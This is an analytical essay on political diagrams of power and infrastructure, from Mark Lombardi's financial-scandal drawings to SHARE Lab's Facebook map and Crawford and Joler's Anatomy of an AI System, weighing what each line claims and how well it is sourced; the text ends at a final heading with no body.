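# Diagrams of AI and internet infrastructure as political critique

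## What these diagrams are and where the practice comes from

In 1999 the American artist Mark Lombardi finished a pencil drawing, a little over a metre wide, of the oil companies where George W. Bush had made his business career. It arranges the names of dozens of people, banks and firms along three timelines, with arcs and arrows showing who paid, controlled or took over whom.

Since the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers and artists, among them Vladan Joler, Kate Crawford and Matteo Pasquinelli, have drawn very large diagrams of the mines, factories, data flows, workers and owners behind digital devices, internet platforms and AI systems. They intend the diagrams as arguments about who bears the burden of these systems and who profits from them. Lombardi and a few others had already developed much of the method by diagramming banks, governments and company boards. Those older diagrams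 make it easier to see how the method works and where it can go wrong.

An analytical diagram is a drawing of parts and the relations between them, made to explain or criticise a system and not just depict it. The essay *About Diagrams* quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of a diagram as a design that "explains rather than represents". One example is a drawing that joins a data centre to its owner, its power station and the town that supplies its cooling water, whereas a photograph of the data centre would only depict it. Each of the things joined is a node, and each line is a link, which the person drawing it uses to claim a relation between two nodes, such as that a company owns the building.

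A counter-map is a map made to challenge the picture that states or companies give. *The Artists Countermapping the World* (Apostolatos, 2026) describes one that the Venezuelan artist and geographer Claudio Perna made in 1977. On a map of water resources on Venezuela's border with Colombia, Perna put an image in which another artist had written Colombia's name in Coca-Cola lettering.

Infrastructure is the physical and organisational base of a digital service. For a video call, it includes the undersea cable and the crew who repair it. A supply chain is the sequence of firms and workers that turn raw material into a finished product or service. Cobalt, for example, passes from a mine through a refinery and a battery factory into a phone. Extractivism is an economy based on taking resources from a place or a people while most of the gain goes elsewhere. The standard example is a colony that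 exports ore and keeps little of the price. In some of the later diagrams, the term also covers data and knowledge. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings are hidden. Someone who applies for a loan online, for example, sees the form and the refusal but not how the decision was made.

Drawings of systems can do at least three jobs. They can show where things are, as a map of undersea cables does, and on such a map a line in the wrong place is an error. They can show quantities, like William Playfair's eighteenth-century charts of imports and exports, which *Networks of Corruption* (Zdebik, 2011) discusses as part of the background to Lombardi's work. They can also show how things are related. The Fisher Library's *II. Network Diagrams* defines a network diagram as one in which shapes represent elements or people and connecting lines represent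 their relationships. One drawing may do more than one of these jobs. For example, the eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay joined columns of figures with zigzag lines to show how spending and products moved through an economy.

The political diagrams mostly show relationships. That suits their subject, since ownership and influence have no location on a globe, but the position of a node usually measures nothing. Many arrangements fit the same data, as Edward Tufte's *visualizing social networks* points out, and what a viewer infers may depend on the arrangement. Links also don't show how strong a relation is unless the maker adds that information. The Vistorian's *Node-link Diagram*, a guide to one piece of network-drawing software, lists line thickness as an optional way to show this. Without it, a controlling stake and a passing acquaintance can look the same. The designer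 Ben Fry, who put Lombardi forward as an overlooked figure, warns in *Learning from Lombardi* that network diagrams are often attractive for their complexity, and that this tends to hide how badly they convey their data.

### Harley and the politics of maps

People who make political diagrams distrust official pictures, as do scholars of critical cartography, who study maps as instruments of power. The field's best-known text is J. B. Harley's *Deconstructing the Map* (1989). Harley, a geographer at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, wanted historians to stop accepting cartographers' description of maps as neutral measurement.

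Harley argues that mapmakers follow two sets of rules. Manuals explain the technical rules for surveying and drawing, but leave out the cultural rules, which come from the mapmaker's society and its ideas of rank, religion and nation. Harley sums up one such rule as "the more powerful, the more prominent". Jacques Gomboust's map of Paris, from a survey of 1652, shows churches and important mansions as recognisable buildings, but ordinary private houses as identical points. Such a map ranks the city's inhabitants even if the survey behind it is exact.

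Harley argues that maps serve those who commission them and that mapmaking also has a power of its own, though people often reduce his argument to the first claim. Behind most cartographers, he writes, there is a patron, and monarchs, ministers and churches ordered maps for their own ends, from fixing boundaries to fighting wars. The internal power needs no instruction from anybody, because a mapmaker has to select, classify and rank, and those choices shape what later users of the map can think about. In colonial North America, Harley writes, Europeans found it easy to draw lines across the territories of Indian nations without sensing that these were political communities. Once printed, such lines gain an authority that is hard to dislodge.

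Belgium's colonial resource maps show the patron's influence more plainly. Four monumental wall maps from 1910 still hang in the Royal Museum for Central Africa outside Brussels. According to Apostolatos, they give exchange rates for resources, prices tied to extraction and even the market value of enslaved people, and were originally meant to persuade viewers to invest in colonial expansion. Harley's point hardly depends on whether the prices were right. The maps show investors what there is to take and what it will sell for, but people who lived on the land would have had other questions.

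Harley argued that accuracy and a plain style are themselves means of persuasion. He was answering an objection he expected from cartographers, that a road map naturally exaggerates roads because drivers need them, but a properly scientific map is different. His answer seems right about selection and emphasis, but it does not show that any particular map is false, since a map can serve its patron's interests and still show a coastline accurately. Harley also held that all maps argue for something, which must include counter-maps, and these have authors, funders and omissions too. A viewer who discounts the Belgian maps because of their funding therefore cannot consistently trust a critical diagram because of its author.

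### Mark Lombardi's drawings of financial scandals

Lombardi came to this kind of drawing through research. He had worked as a reference librarian in Houston, and in the 1980s he began a card index on political and financial corruption for a planned book. Zdebik reports that he eventually filled 14,500 cards. He started sketching because he could no longer keep the stories straight, and the drawings were his main work from 1994 until his death in 2000.

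In *The Recent Drawings* (2001), Lombardi describes how he made his diagrams. He chose a bank, a financial group or a set of people, collected news-agency reports and other published accounts, condensed them into short notes, and arranged the notes until an image emerged. He used stacked parallel lines to show dates. He drew the story in black and marked lawsuits, indictments and other legal action in red. His reading list has 27 books, many by journalists, and includes the independent counsel's final report on the Iran-Contra affair. When he found a new fact, he drew a new version, and some drawings reached a fifth or seventh version.

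In Lombardi's drawings, a curve with an arrowhead at one end means "some kind of influence or control", and a curve with arrowheads at both ends means a mutual relationship or association. Dashes and corkscrews show money moving. Lombardi Networks, a project that turns the drawings into machine-readable data, has counted the types of link in twelve of them. *Some simple statistics on the networks* reports that about 63 per cent of the 923 links assert influence or control, 19 per cent an association and 11 per cent a financial transaction. The twelve drawings are an arbitrary selection, so the shares may not hold for the rest. The most common type of line in this sample is also one of the vaguest, since it can cover both a parent company's hold on a subsidiary and a word of advice from a friend.

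The Bush drawing is well suited to checking individual links. Lombardi Networks' transcription of *George W. Bush, Harken Energy, Jackson Stephens. c. 1979-1990. 5th Version* has 111 links and 86 nodes, some of which are date labels and captions. James R. Bath, a Texas businessman, appears in the upper left, with 13 lines meeting at his name, more than at any other.

The link from Bath to Arbusto Energy, a partnership that Bush controlled, stands for a payment, which the critic Frances Richard puts at $50,000 in 1979 (*Obsessive—Generous*, 2001). Another link joins Bath to Sheik Salim bin Laden of Saudi Arabia. Press reports described Bath as the American agent of several Saudi investors, including Salim, and tax records showed that Bath took a 5 per cent fee on their investments. Each link has some basis in the record, but someone who follows one to the other will conclude that Saudi money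 went into Arbusto. For that conclusion, Richard cites only unnamed oil insiders, who reasoned that Bath had little capital of his own.

The drawing also connects Osama bin Laden to Bath, but the business relationship Richard describes is between Bath and Osama's older brother, Salim. Most viewers in 1999 would have passed over Osama's name, which became hard to overlook after September 2001, although the line and the evidence behind it had not changed.

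Further along, Arbusto merges into Spectrum 7, which Harken Energy then buys. These links are among the easiest to check because takeovers leave paperwork, but the financing is harder to verify. According to the New Zealand news site Scoop, a weaker source than the others, the Arkansas investment banker Jackson Stephens arranged for the Union Bank of Switzerland to buy $25 million of Harken stock when the company ran short of cash.

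The link between Harken and Bahrain is well documented. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Right on the money*, the trade journal *Platt's Oilgram News* reported on January 30, 1990 that a Harken subsidiary had signed a production-sharing contract with the Bahraini government. It is less clear why Bahrain picked a company that had never drilled a well at sea. Richard reports only an assumption in the oil industry that the contract was a favour to the Bush family.

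The drawing then covers the sale of Bush's own shares. One caption reads "July 1990: Bush bails out with profit", and the next puts Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait two weeks later. Richard dates the sale to June 20, six weeks before Iraq invaded on August 2. The shorter gap looks more like inside knowledge. The Canadian magazine The Walrus also gives two weeks, and adds that Bush was suspected of insider trading but never charged.

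Lombardi claimed that every fact and connection in his work was true and came from the public record. The claim mostly holds for this drawing, apart from one doubtful date. But the story a viewer takes away depends on motives and favours, for which there is much less evidence than for the payments and contracts. Richard tells of a *Wall Street Journal* writer who stood over the drawing for forty minutes. The writer knew every character, and his own paper had reported the link between Bush and bin Laden, but he said he had not fully understood the implications until he saw it all laid out. His reaction can be taken as proof that a diagram adds understanding, but it is equally an example of how a layout suggests things that its sources never established.

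Most visitors also couldn't check the connections Lombardi drew without redoing his research, because he usually kept his index cards out of his exhibitions. According to his dealer, Joe Amrhein, Lombardi regarded the cards as a private code, but he agreed to show some of them in New York in 2000.

The drawings look authoritative from across the room. As *Cabinet* magazine observed in 2001, they signify "diagram" well before a viewer can read a word. Computer scientists have since shown that this look can be reproduced whatever the content. *Lombardi Drawings of Graphs* (2010) defines the style mathematically. Links are circular arcs that leave each node at equal angles, so thirteen links would be about 28 degrees apart. The paper then gives algorithms that produce such drawings for several classes of network, and these work equally well on false data.

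### Bureau d'Études and They Rule

The French artists Léonore Bonaccini and Xavier Fourt, who work together as Bureau d'Études, map whole systems rather than single scandals. transmediale's *Bureau d'études* describes their large, extensively researched murals, such as *Governing by Networks* (2003), which shows the ties between global media conglomerates. Lombardi made unique drawings for galleries, while Bureau d'Études printed charts by the thousand and also gave them away as files. The charts are dense with pictographs, text and connecting lines. According to diffrakt's review *Bureau d'Études, An Atlas of Agendas*, the book of collected maps comes with a magnifying lens, and readers need it.

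Bureau d'études' chart *World Government* (2004) covers what the page for their *Atlas of agendas* (2015) calls an "intellectual complex" able to set the norms of capitalism. It includes financial groups, think tanks, intelligence services, mafias and accounting firms. The existence of this complex is as much a theory as a finding, and no single line on the chart could establish it. Some of the lines are still strong because they show links that have a legal meaning and can be measured, such as shareholdings. In a text on mapping world government, the Russian collective Chto Delat answers the charge of conspiracy theory by citing one such link: Edward and Abigail Johnson together controlled 36.5 per cent of the voting stock in the company behind Fidelity, which managed $883 billion in 2001.

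The same text also says that powerful families coordinate through marriages, elite schools and private clubs, but the evidence for this is weaker. *American Clubs* (2005) links politicians to societies such as Skull & Bones, and some of the members to weapons manufacturers. A membership list can prove that two people belonged to the same club, but not that they coordinated anything there. Zdebik, who is sympathetic, concedes that these maps seem to feed a taste for uncovering secret networks.

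*They Rule*, a website that the designer Josh On launched in 2001 with the San Francisco studio Futurefarmers, maps only the links between companies that share a director. The data for the 2004 edition came from company directories and filings with the US securities regulator, according to New York's Museum of Modern Art. A visitor picks a company, opens its board table and clicks on a director to see which other boards that person sits on. A director's icon grows fatter with each additional board. David Farber's mailing-list post *They Rule, real fun to look at and informative* (2001) passes on the example of the former senator Sam Nunn, who links General Electric, Texaco and Dell. Visitors can also save and annotate their own maps, and On cheerfully admits in *From They Rule to We Rule* (2002) that this adds misinformation as well as information.

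More than 90 per cent of the hundred largest companies' boards in 2001 shared at least one member with another board in the group. One shared director out of a dozen is enough to count, so the figure shows how common the ties were but is a poor measure of their strength. American antitrust law assumes that some such ties matter. It bars competing corporations from sharing directors because a shared director may discourage one company from competing hard against the other and makes collusion easier (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025). One of the site's best-known finds is a looser tie between Coca-Cola and Pepsi, whose directors sat together on the board of a third company, the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb. This gave them a regular occasion to meet, but the diagram doesn't show what they discussed.

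Research suggests that business practices spread through shared directors. But Nai Lamb, a professor at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga quoted in Fortune (2023), sees no problem with that. Lamb's study, unpublished at the time, suggested that directors may carry socially responsible practices from one board to another. A diagram would show the same link whether the directors passed on price plans or environmental policies.

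In an interview with the designer Sebastian Campion in *TIMESHIFT* (2004), Josh On also argued that talk of a "network society" suits people in power, because everybody is in some network, while class depends on a person's place in production. Workers in the United States, he said, have more in common with workers in Iraq or France than with their own bosses. Two such workers may have no contact, so a diagram of contacts would not show what they share.

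*They Rule* is the easiest of these works to check because its scope is narrow. The diagrams of digital systems are broader and so harder to check. On a single sheet, a line may stand for a shipment of ore, a share in a company, a transfer of data or a resemblance between two centuries, and the maker may have found it in a company filing or in a work of theory. A reader of any of these diagrams therefore has to ask what a line asserts and what evidence supports it.

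## Facebook Algorithmic Factory (2016): mapping a platform from outside

In August 2016 the Serbian research group SHARE Lab published *Facebook Algorithmic Factory*, a large map and three essays about how Facebook sorts its users into groups that advertisers can pay to reach. Vladan Joler drew the map and wrote the essays with Andrej Petrovski, a specialist in digital forensics. None of the researchers had access to Facebook's internal systems. Some links on the map show things anyone could look up at the time, such as the options in Facebook's advertising tool. Others are guesses about the steps in between. SHARE Lab's later essay, *The Human Fabric of the Facebook Pyramid* (2017), covers Facebook's staff.

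### SHARE Lab's earlier studies

SHARE Lab grew out of the SHARE Foundation, which began in 2011 by organising gatherings of up to 2,000 internet activists. According to Joler and Minichbauer's interview *Quantification Madness* (2018), the organisers realised that meetings alone didn't make them much better at dealing with problems. They recruited lawyers, media theorists and people with forensic skills, and helped Serbian journalists and independent news sites investigate online attacks. Some members then formed the lab because they wanted to do more research.

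One early project mapped the country's internet providers. As Petrovski explains in *Mapping the Internet Infrastructure in Serbia*, the group sent test messages to the internet addresses of Serbian organisations and recorded which machines each message passed through. This gave more than 300,000 addresses, which the group narrowed to 4,067 main routers and servers. The maps became useful in December 2014, when the government proposed that providers block unlicensed gambling sites and pay for the equipment themselves. Almost all the main nodes in Telekom Serbia's network led to two servers, so the group could estimate what kind of equipment the company would have to buy. The government withdrew the proposal after the foundation published an analysis and ran a media campaign, though it is hard to say how much the maps contributed.

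In another study, part of its *Invisible Infrastructures* series, SHARE Lab followed a single packet of data from Novi Sad to a Facebook data centre in North Carolina, a journey of over 9,000 kilometres that took about a second. The group traced stops in Belgrade, Frankfurt and Dublin. It could not trace the next stop, a farm in Cornwall where British intelligence reportedly copied data from transatlantic cables, but included it because the packet had probably gone that way. Like the later Facebook map, the route combines measured links with a guess.

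In July 2015 someone leaked the internal emails of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. As SHARE Lab reported in *Hacking Team* (2015), the emails showed that at least one Serbian security service had negotiated to buy the software. SHARE Lab then studied only the email headers from about 60 accounts. A header records who wrote to whom and when, and sometimes reveals the sender's location. The group found that the company's best-connected person sent the most emails at around 4 a.m., and that this pattern changed for a week in September 2014, when he was in Singapore. The group could also reconstruct employees' flights, because a travel agency had put passengers' names and airport codes in its subject lines. The group admitted that subject lines are arguably content, so the study is slightly weaker evidence of what metadata can reveal than it seems.

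### Inferring what happens inside Facebook

Joler and Petrovski mapped Facebook without a leak to work from. They listed everything they could find that goes into the platform or comes out of it, then tried to work out the stages between. SHARE Foundation's *Immaterial Labour and Data Harvesting* (2016), the first of the three essays, includes a table of their sources. For the inputs, they read the data policies of Facebook and the companies it owned, noted every field a user could fill in, and looked at the cookies and phone permissions Facebook uses to gather data elsewhere. They also used a 2011 audit of Facebook's Irish subsidiary. For the outputs, they went through the steps of creating an advertisement and noted every kind of person an advertiser could target.

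The middle was much harder to map. Joler and Petrovski had hoped to measure the algorithms directly, but so many inputs affect what Facebook shows a person that they couldn't tell which one was responsible, and even visiting a website adds to the data. Instead they studied Facebook's developer interface, which lets other companies' programs exchange data with the platform and so shows what types of object it keeps. They also searched a database of around 8,000 Facebook patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using a method, but it doesn't show that the owner uses it. They added that patents become public about two years after a company files them, by which time Facebook had probably replaced some of the methods.

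The inputs are better documented, partly because SHARE Lab had measured some of them itself. Cookies are small pieces of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and companies use them to recognise the same person on different sites. SHARE Lab's *Invisible Infrastructures* (2015) examined the 50 websites most visited in Serbia and found 174 types of cookie from 87 outside companies, with an average of seven on each site. Google had cookies on 90 per cent of the sites, Facebook on 46 per cent and Twitter on 24 per cent. If a page has a Like button, the visitor's browser identifies the page to Facebook and also sends the visitor's Facebook identity if there is one. In 2016 Joler and Petrovski wrote that Facebook's trackers reached almost half of the web, but their evidence was 23 popular sites in Serbia.

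The list of inputs has some smaller faults. The first essay says that Facebook owned seven other companies, but names ten. One of these was the video-advertising firm LiveRail, which Facebook already planned to shut down, according to May 2016 press reports noted in *Digital Labour in the Platform Economy* (2018). The same article supports a more important item on the list, Facebook's partnerships with data brokers such as Acxiom and Datalogix, which supplied information about what people bought offline.

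### From a photo to a target group

The social graph is at the centre of the map. It is Facebook's record of everything on the platform as objects and the connections between them. In the interview with Minichbauer, Joler used a photo upload as an example. The user is one node, the picture is another, and the link between them is "uploaded".

Suppose a woman photographs her friends in a bar and uploads the picture from her phone. According to the patents that SHARE Lab describes, a logging program records the upload in an action store. The picture goes into a content store under its own identification number, and an edge store keeps the link between the picture and the woman. A profile store holds what she has told Facebook about herself. When she tags the bar or a friend likes the picture, Facebook adds another link and can then connect her with everyone else who liked the picture.

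Other programs then look for clues about the user. One patent describes how to extract topics and keywords from what people post. Another covers reading the signature a camera leaves in its pictures, which can show that two accounts use the same device. A third, on estimating household income, includes recognising the brands people wear in their photos.

A program then groups people by interest. It starts with those who have openly declared an interest, for example by liking a page about red wine, and then looks at the people connected to them. In the essay's example, someone with a few weak ties to white-wine drinkers and stronger ties to red-wine drinkers counts as a red-wine drinker. The woman could therefore end up in the red-wine group without ever having mentioned wine. Facebook can test the group by counting how many of its members click on a suitable advertisement.

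The evidence gets weaker with each step from user activity to ad targeting. The developer interface shows that uploads, tags and likes become links, and the patents show that Facebook had thought of ways to process them. Joler and Petrovski acknowledged that they relied on assumptions for the last step, which connects the processed data to categories in the advertising tool. Some of these assumptions are safe, such as the link between the gender people enter in their profiles and the option to target by gender. They also had a plausible source for the "frequent travellers" category, a patent for working out people's routines from their hourly location. But for "ethnic affinity", which let advertisers pick African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic users, they could only suggest that Facebook probably analysed people's social connections.

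Joler later said he thought that only the first layer of grouping follows human logic. He compared the rest to an Amazon warehouse where software decides which goods share a shelf and workers can't find anything without it. If that is right, red wine is a misleadingly simple example, because many of the groups would have no name to write on a map.

### Is using Facebook work?

Joler and Petrovski use the word "factory" in the title to make a claim about labour. They are among the authors who count ordinary users' activity as digital labour, meaning paid or unpaid work for digital firms. They wrote that more than a billion people spend an average of at least 20 minutes a day liking, commenting and scrolling, which adds up to over 300 million hours of free labour every day.

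The arithmetic is right. A billion people at 20 minutes each make about 333 million hours a day, or 122 billion a year. Facebook's revenue in 2015 was $17.93 billion, so it took in about 15 cents for each hour of use. If all 1.6 billion active users also mentioned in the essay had spent 20 minutes a day on the site, revenue per hour would be about 9 cents.

It isn't clear that Facebook owed its users a wage, though fifteen cents an hour would be a terrible one. Even if the company had given them all its revenue, the average user would have received about $18 for the year. The calculation shows that a very large business can run on small amounts per person. It doesn't separate the revenue that came from users' efforts from the revenue that came from the work of Facebook's staff, and it counts an hour of idle scrolling the same as an hour of writing posts. It also leaves out the data that Facebook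 collects while people are on other sites.

The idea of free labour online is older than Facebook. In *Free labor*, the media scholar Tiziana Terranova (2000) argued that users' unpaid work, which is voluntary and sometimes exploited, is the most consistent trait of the internet economy. Its 2003 online version, *Free Labor*, opens with examples that include America Online's 15,000 volunteers. Volunteers may do jobs that a company would otherwise pay for, but counting scrolling as labour takes a further argument. Kristian Lukic, a guest author for SHARE Lab, looked for one in a Danish experiment with 1,095 daily Facebook users. Those who gave up the platform for a week said they felt more satisfied and less lonely. Lukic saw parallels with relief from working conditions, though people can also feel better after giving up habits that aren't work.

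Christian Fuchs (2012), in *With or Without Marx?*, argues more systematically that Facebook exploits its users. In Marx's theory, the value of a commodity depends on the labour time needed to make it. Fuchs argues that Facebook's commodity is the data it uses to sell targeted advertisements, which users produce by spending time on the site. Facebook reported that users spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on the site in January 2011. Fuchs calculated that this amounted to almost 64 billion hours a year, or about 35 million full-time jobs. Marx's rate of exploitation is unpaid labour time divided by paid labour time, so Fuchs calls the exploitation of users infinite because they get no pay.

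Fuchs was replying to *Value in Informational Capitalism and on the Internet* (Arvidsson and Colleoni, 2011), which argues that the value of social media has little to do with time and that companies realise it mainly on financial markets. In a passage Fuchs quotes, the paper divides Facebook's 2010 profit of $355 million among its users and gets about 70 cents each, which does not look like infinite exploitation. Fuchs answers that this confuses value, which Marx measures in hours, with price, which is an amount of money. He adds that people do unpaid work in many other places too, so the 70 cents reflects only part of it. His reply is consistent with Marx, but someone who doesn't already accept the theory has little reason to treat an infinite rate of exploitation as a measurement, since it comes from dividing by zero.

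Facebook's ad pricing partly supports the critics. According to *Digital Labour in the Platform Economy*, advertisers bid for space in an auction, and their payment depends on how many people click. An hour of use therefore has no fixed price. But Fuchs points out that time still matters, because a person who stays longer produces more data and sees more ads.

Comor (2015) thinks that both sides misread Marx. According to Sørensen's review of the debate, *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies* (2024), Comor would count only the company's employees as exploited, productive workers, because a concept of exploitation that applies everywhere is useless for analysis. Many recent authors prefer to call Facebook's profits a form of rent. In their view, Facebook takes a share of value that other people have produced, more like a landlord than a factory owner.

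Sørensen disagrees, arguing that users can count as productive workers because their data goes into something Facebook sells, targeted advertising space. One of his examples is a supermarket cashier, who counts as unproductive in Marx's sense when the supermarket employs her but as productive when a job agency sells her work to the supermarket, although she does the same work in both cases. The dispute is therefore largely about how to define productive labour, and adding detail to Joler's map would not settle it.

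In a table of four types of society, Joler and Petrovski assign labour to humans in agrarian, industrial and information societies, but to algorithms in an "algorithmic society". There, users supply the raw material and their profiles are the products. This fits badly with the 300 million hours, which count users' time as labour. It is also hard to reconcile with Fuchs's theory that value comes from human labour time, because an algorithm has no working day to exploit. Joler and Crawford later drew a scheme related to this table as a triangle of production in *Anatomy of an AI System*.

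### Facebook's paid staff

SHARE Lab's 2017 essay is about the people Facebook pays. The group collected the LinkedIn profiles of 1,000 people who said they worked or had worked there, when the company had roughly 12,700 employees. It also collected the public biographies of Facebook's managers and directors. The group named Lombardi, *They Rule* and Bureau d'Études as models. Its graph of the management links the director Marc Andreessen to eBay, for example, and Peter Thiel to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose clients included the CIA.

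Most of the employees in the sample had studied in the United States, and many had joined straight from university. Those who came from other companies most often came from Google. SHARE Lab concluded that Facebook represents American elites rather than its users around the world. But the profiles show where people studied, which may not be where they come from, so an engineer from India with a Stanford degree would have looked American. The group also saw the movement of staff between Google and Facebook as a sign that the two cooperate, although rivals competing for engineers would show the same pattern. SHARE Lab conceded that public data can indicate such a problem but can't prove it.

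The essay also contains plain errors, such as describing Colin Stretch, who was Facebook's general counsel, as its leading engineering manager. More seriously, it leaves out the hidden labour in related companies in poorer countries, a gap the group acknowledged. Those workers probably have a stronger claim to be called exploited than software engineers or Facebook users do.

### A symbolic map

In 2016 Joler and Petrovski compared their map with the world map that the Italian cartographer Fra Mauro made around 1450. They added that even this comparison might be too optimistic, because geography changes slowly and Facebook changes every day. In 2018 Joler told Minichbauer that the map was more symbolic than accurate. Its parts came from different times, and the process had probably never looked like that at any one moment. He still thought it could help people understand how complex the system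 was.

This matters most for the long paths across the map. The map still shows what data Facebook's policies allowed it to collect and whom advertisers could target in 2016, because Joler and Petrovski took that information from published pages. But a path from a photo to an advertising category may describe a process that never existed. The third essay identifies which part was assumption, but someone who saw only the map could easily miss that.

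Joler had also come to doubt that transparency would solve the problem. He said that by the time outsiders worked out how an algorithm functioned, Facebook would have changed it, and that no independent group or even government could match the company's resources. Scholars of transparency have raised similar doubts. Joler also asked who would benefit from disclosure. When he searched for Facebook's algorithms, the first results came mainly from marketing agencies that wanted to exploit them, and full disclosure might have helped firms like Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that targeted voters. These are good reasons not to expect a complete and current map, but they count less against narrower checks, such as the discovery that Facebook offered advertisers a choice of ethnic groups, which didn't require seeing its code.

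In their last essay, Joler and Petrovski guessed that nobody inside Facebook had a full map of its algorithms either. Court testimony later gave this some support. During a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a court-appointed expert, Daniel Garrie, tried to establish where 55 Facebook subsystems might store personal data. The Intercept (2022) reported that Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, didn't believe any single person could answer. Neither he nor Steven Elia, a software engineering manager, recognised all the systems on the list, according to HuffPost. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that machines had inferred about users, Zarashaw said he didn't know. The security expert Bruce Schneier wasn't surprised, and wrote in *Facebook Has No Idea What Data It Has* (2022) that such systems are now too complex for any human to understand.

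The engineers may have overstated the difficulty. Facebook was in a dispute over how much it had to disclose, so it had an interest in making the task look hopeless, and Zarashaw did say that a large team effort might find an answer. The questions were also about where Facebook kept its data, not how its algorithms sorted people. Still, the testimony suggests that one part of the map is too simple. Joler and Petrovski took four data stores from the patents, for actions, content, links and profiles, while Facebook's engineers struggled to say what was in 55 subsystems.

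## Anatomy of an AI System (2018): the Amazon Echo from mine to waste dump

The Amazon Echo is a speaker with microphones that lets people talk to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler (2018) tried to map everything needed to make, run and dispose of one Echo. The accompanying 21-part essay opens with a woman carrying a sleeping child into a room and asking Alexa to turn on the hall lights. Crawford and Joler argue that this small convenience depends on mines, factories, cargo ships and data centres around the world, and on a great deal of badly paid work.

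The AI Now Institute and SHARE Lab published *Anatomy of an AI System* in September 2018. The Victoria and Albert Museum in London exhibited it that month and later acquired it, according to the museum's catalogue entry. Kate Crawford was then a professor at New York University, where she had co-founded AI Now, and a principal researcher at Microsoft, which competes with Amazon in cloud computing. The essay discloses her Microsoft job, and there is no sign that it affected the map, but the job is relevant to Harley's question about a mapmaker's patrons.

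Joler's Facebook map had covered one company's software. The Echo map covers several industries, so it relies much more on other people's research, such as newspaper investigations, company reports, patents, and studies by Amnesty International and Greenpeace.

### From the Earth's crust and back

According to The Glass Room's exhibition text, *Anatomy of an AI System*, the map shows the birth, life and death of an Echo from left to right. It starts on the far left with chemical elements in the Earth's crust. Miners dig up ore, smelters and refiners turn it into metal, other factories turn the metal into components, and workers assemble the components. Ships and trucks carry the goods between these stages. The map also lists dangers to workers and the environment, such as cave-ins and contaminated water at mines and toxic gases in electronics factories.

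The middle of the map shows the Echo in use, and the right side shows what happens after its owner throws it out. Street collectors, waste traders and official recycling schemes pick up old electronics, and dismantlers, many of them working informally and without masks, take them apart. Some parts are sold second-hand. Metal goes back to smelters, and whatever nobody can use is incinerated or buried in a landfill, returning to the ground where the map began.

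Recycling is one reason the left side of the map is hard to check. Smelters melt old metal together with new, so it is nearly impossible to tell which mine any of it came from. Even Intel needed more than four years to make sure its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo.

Crawford and Joler therefore pieced together a typical supply chain from evidence about other companies. Their most specific example is tin from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where some miners dive to suck ore off the seabed. Indonesia's national tin company sells to Samsung and to two solder makers, which supply Sony, LG and Foxconn. Amazon isn't in this chain, and the essay names no mine, smelter or parts maker known to have supplied an Echo. The essay also opens with a cylinder 14.8 centimetres high, but the label on the map is "Amazon Echo Dot", a different model. The left side of the map is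 a good picture of how electronics companies get their parts, but it doesn't trace the Echo's own supply chain, as the subtitle suggests it will.

The essay describes an Amazon patent for a metal cage in which a warehouse worker would travel among moving shelves, and treats it as an extraordinary illustration of alienation. As with Facebook's patents, its existence does not show that anyone has ever worked in such a cage.

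### A triangle inside a triangle

The map shows each stage of production as a triangle, a form Crawford and Joler took from Marx by way of Christian Fuchs. The three corners are labour power (people's ability to work), the means of production (such as tools and raw materials) and the product. At a smelter, for example, these are the workers, the furnaces and ore, and the metal. The metal then becomes a raw material in the next triangle, where other workers make it into components. The map also shows an owner, a profit and waste.

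A row of triangles doesn't show that each stage contains all the earlier ones. Crawford and Joler thought a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle would show this better. Drawing one starts with joining the midpoints of a triangle's sides and removing the middle piece, which leaves three triangles half the size. Repeating this on each remaining triangle, without end, produces the fractal. In the essay, the smallest triangle represents a miner producing ore, a larger one represents the processing of metal, and the largest represents the production of the Echo. The essay places Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive at the time, at the very top like a pharaoh.

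The comparison works best for tools. A truck at a mine is itself a product that depends on steelworks, tyre factories and other mines, and those mines use trucks too. This explains well why nobody could finish such a map.

The Sierpinski triangle works less well for showing exploitation. The map's own income scale shows that workers at different stages are in different positions, but every part of the triangle has the same shape as the whole, which suggests that their positions are much the same. The triangle also doesn't show how much of a product's price goes to the people who made it, and without that figure a well-paid engineer and a child in a mine look equally exploited.

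### What happens to one voice command

The map starts at the top with a person speaking and ends at the bottom with the human knowledge that companies use to train AI systems.

The Echo's seven microphones pick up the woman's request to turn on the lights. The device sends it through her home router and the internet's cables to an Amazon data centre. There, the Alexa Voice Service turns the sound into text, identifies the command and passes it to a program called a skill, made by Amazon or another company. The skill switches on the lights, and the service turns a written reply into speech, which the woman hears as "OK". If she had asked about the weather, Alexa might have fetched the answer from an outside website.

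The map also includes submarine cables, which this request probably doesn't use if the data centre is in the same country as the house. It gives their number as 300 and their total length as 900,000 kilometres, and lists surveillance and sharks among the issues affecting them.

Another part of the map shows how Alexa learned to handle such requests. Recordings of users and more than 20,000 hours of labelled material go into datasets used to train the neural networks that interpret speech. The map lists 80 graphics processors as a resource for this work. It also shows the people who prepare and label data, including research scientists, volunteers and workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for tiny payments.

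At the bottom, two large fans of labels cover almost everything that people record, from fingerprints and school grades to library catalogues, video-game scores and parking meters. Some of this data, such as that from parking meters, probably never helped train Alexa. The link from users' recordings to Alexa's training is a claim about Amazon, whereas the fans show what machine learning in general might use. As with the supply chain, the drawing doesn't show which details are specific to this case and which are typical.

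Crawford and Joler describe the woman as at once a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product. They compare her to the chimera, a monster in Greek myth that was part lion, part goat and part snake. She is a consumer because she bought the Echo, and a resource because Amazon collects, analyses and keeps her commands. They count her as a worker because what she does next helps Amazon judge Alexa's answer. If she repeats the request in the same words, Alexa probably didn't hear her properly. If she rewords it, Alexa probably misunderstood her. If the lights come on and she goes upstairs, the answer was right.

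Amazon does get useful information this way, though whether that makes her a worker depends on the same definitions as in the dispute about Facebook's users. "Product" is the weakest of the four. The essay doesn't explain it, and the map has only a label describing the user as an "object of analysis and targeting". Facebook sells advertisers access to its users, whereas Amazon sold the Echo's user a device and planned to sell her more things through it.

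### The miner's wage and Bezos's fortune

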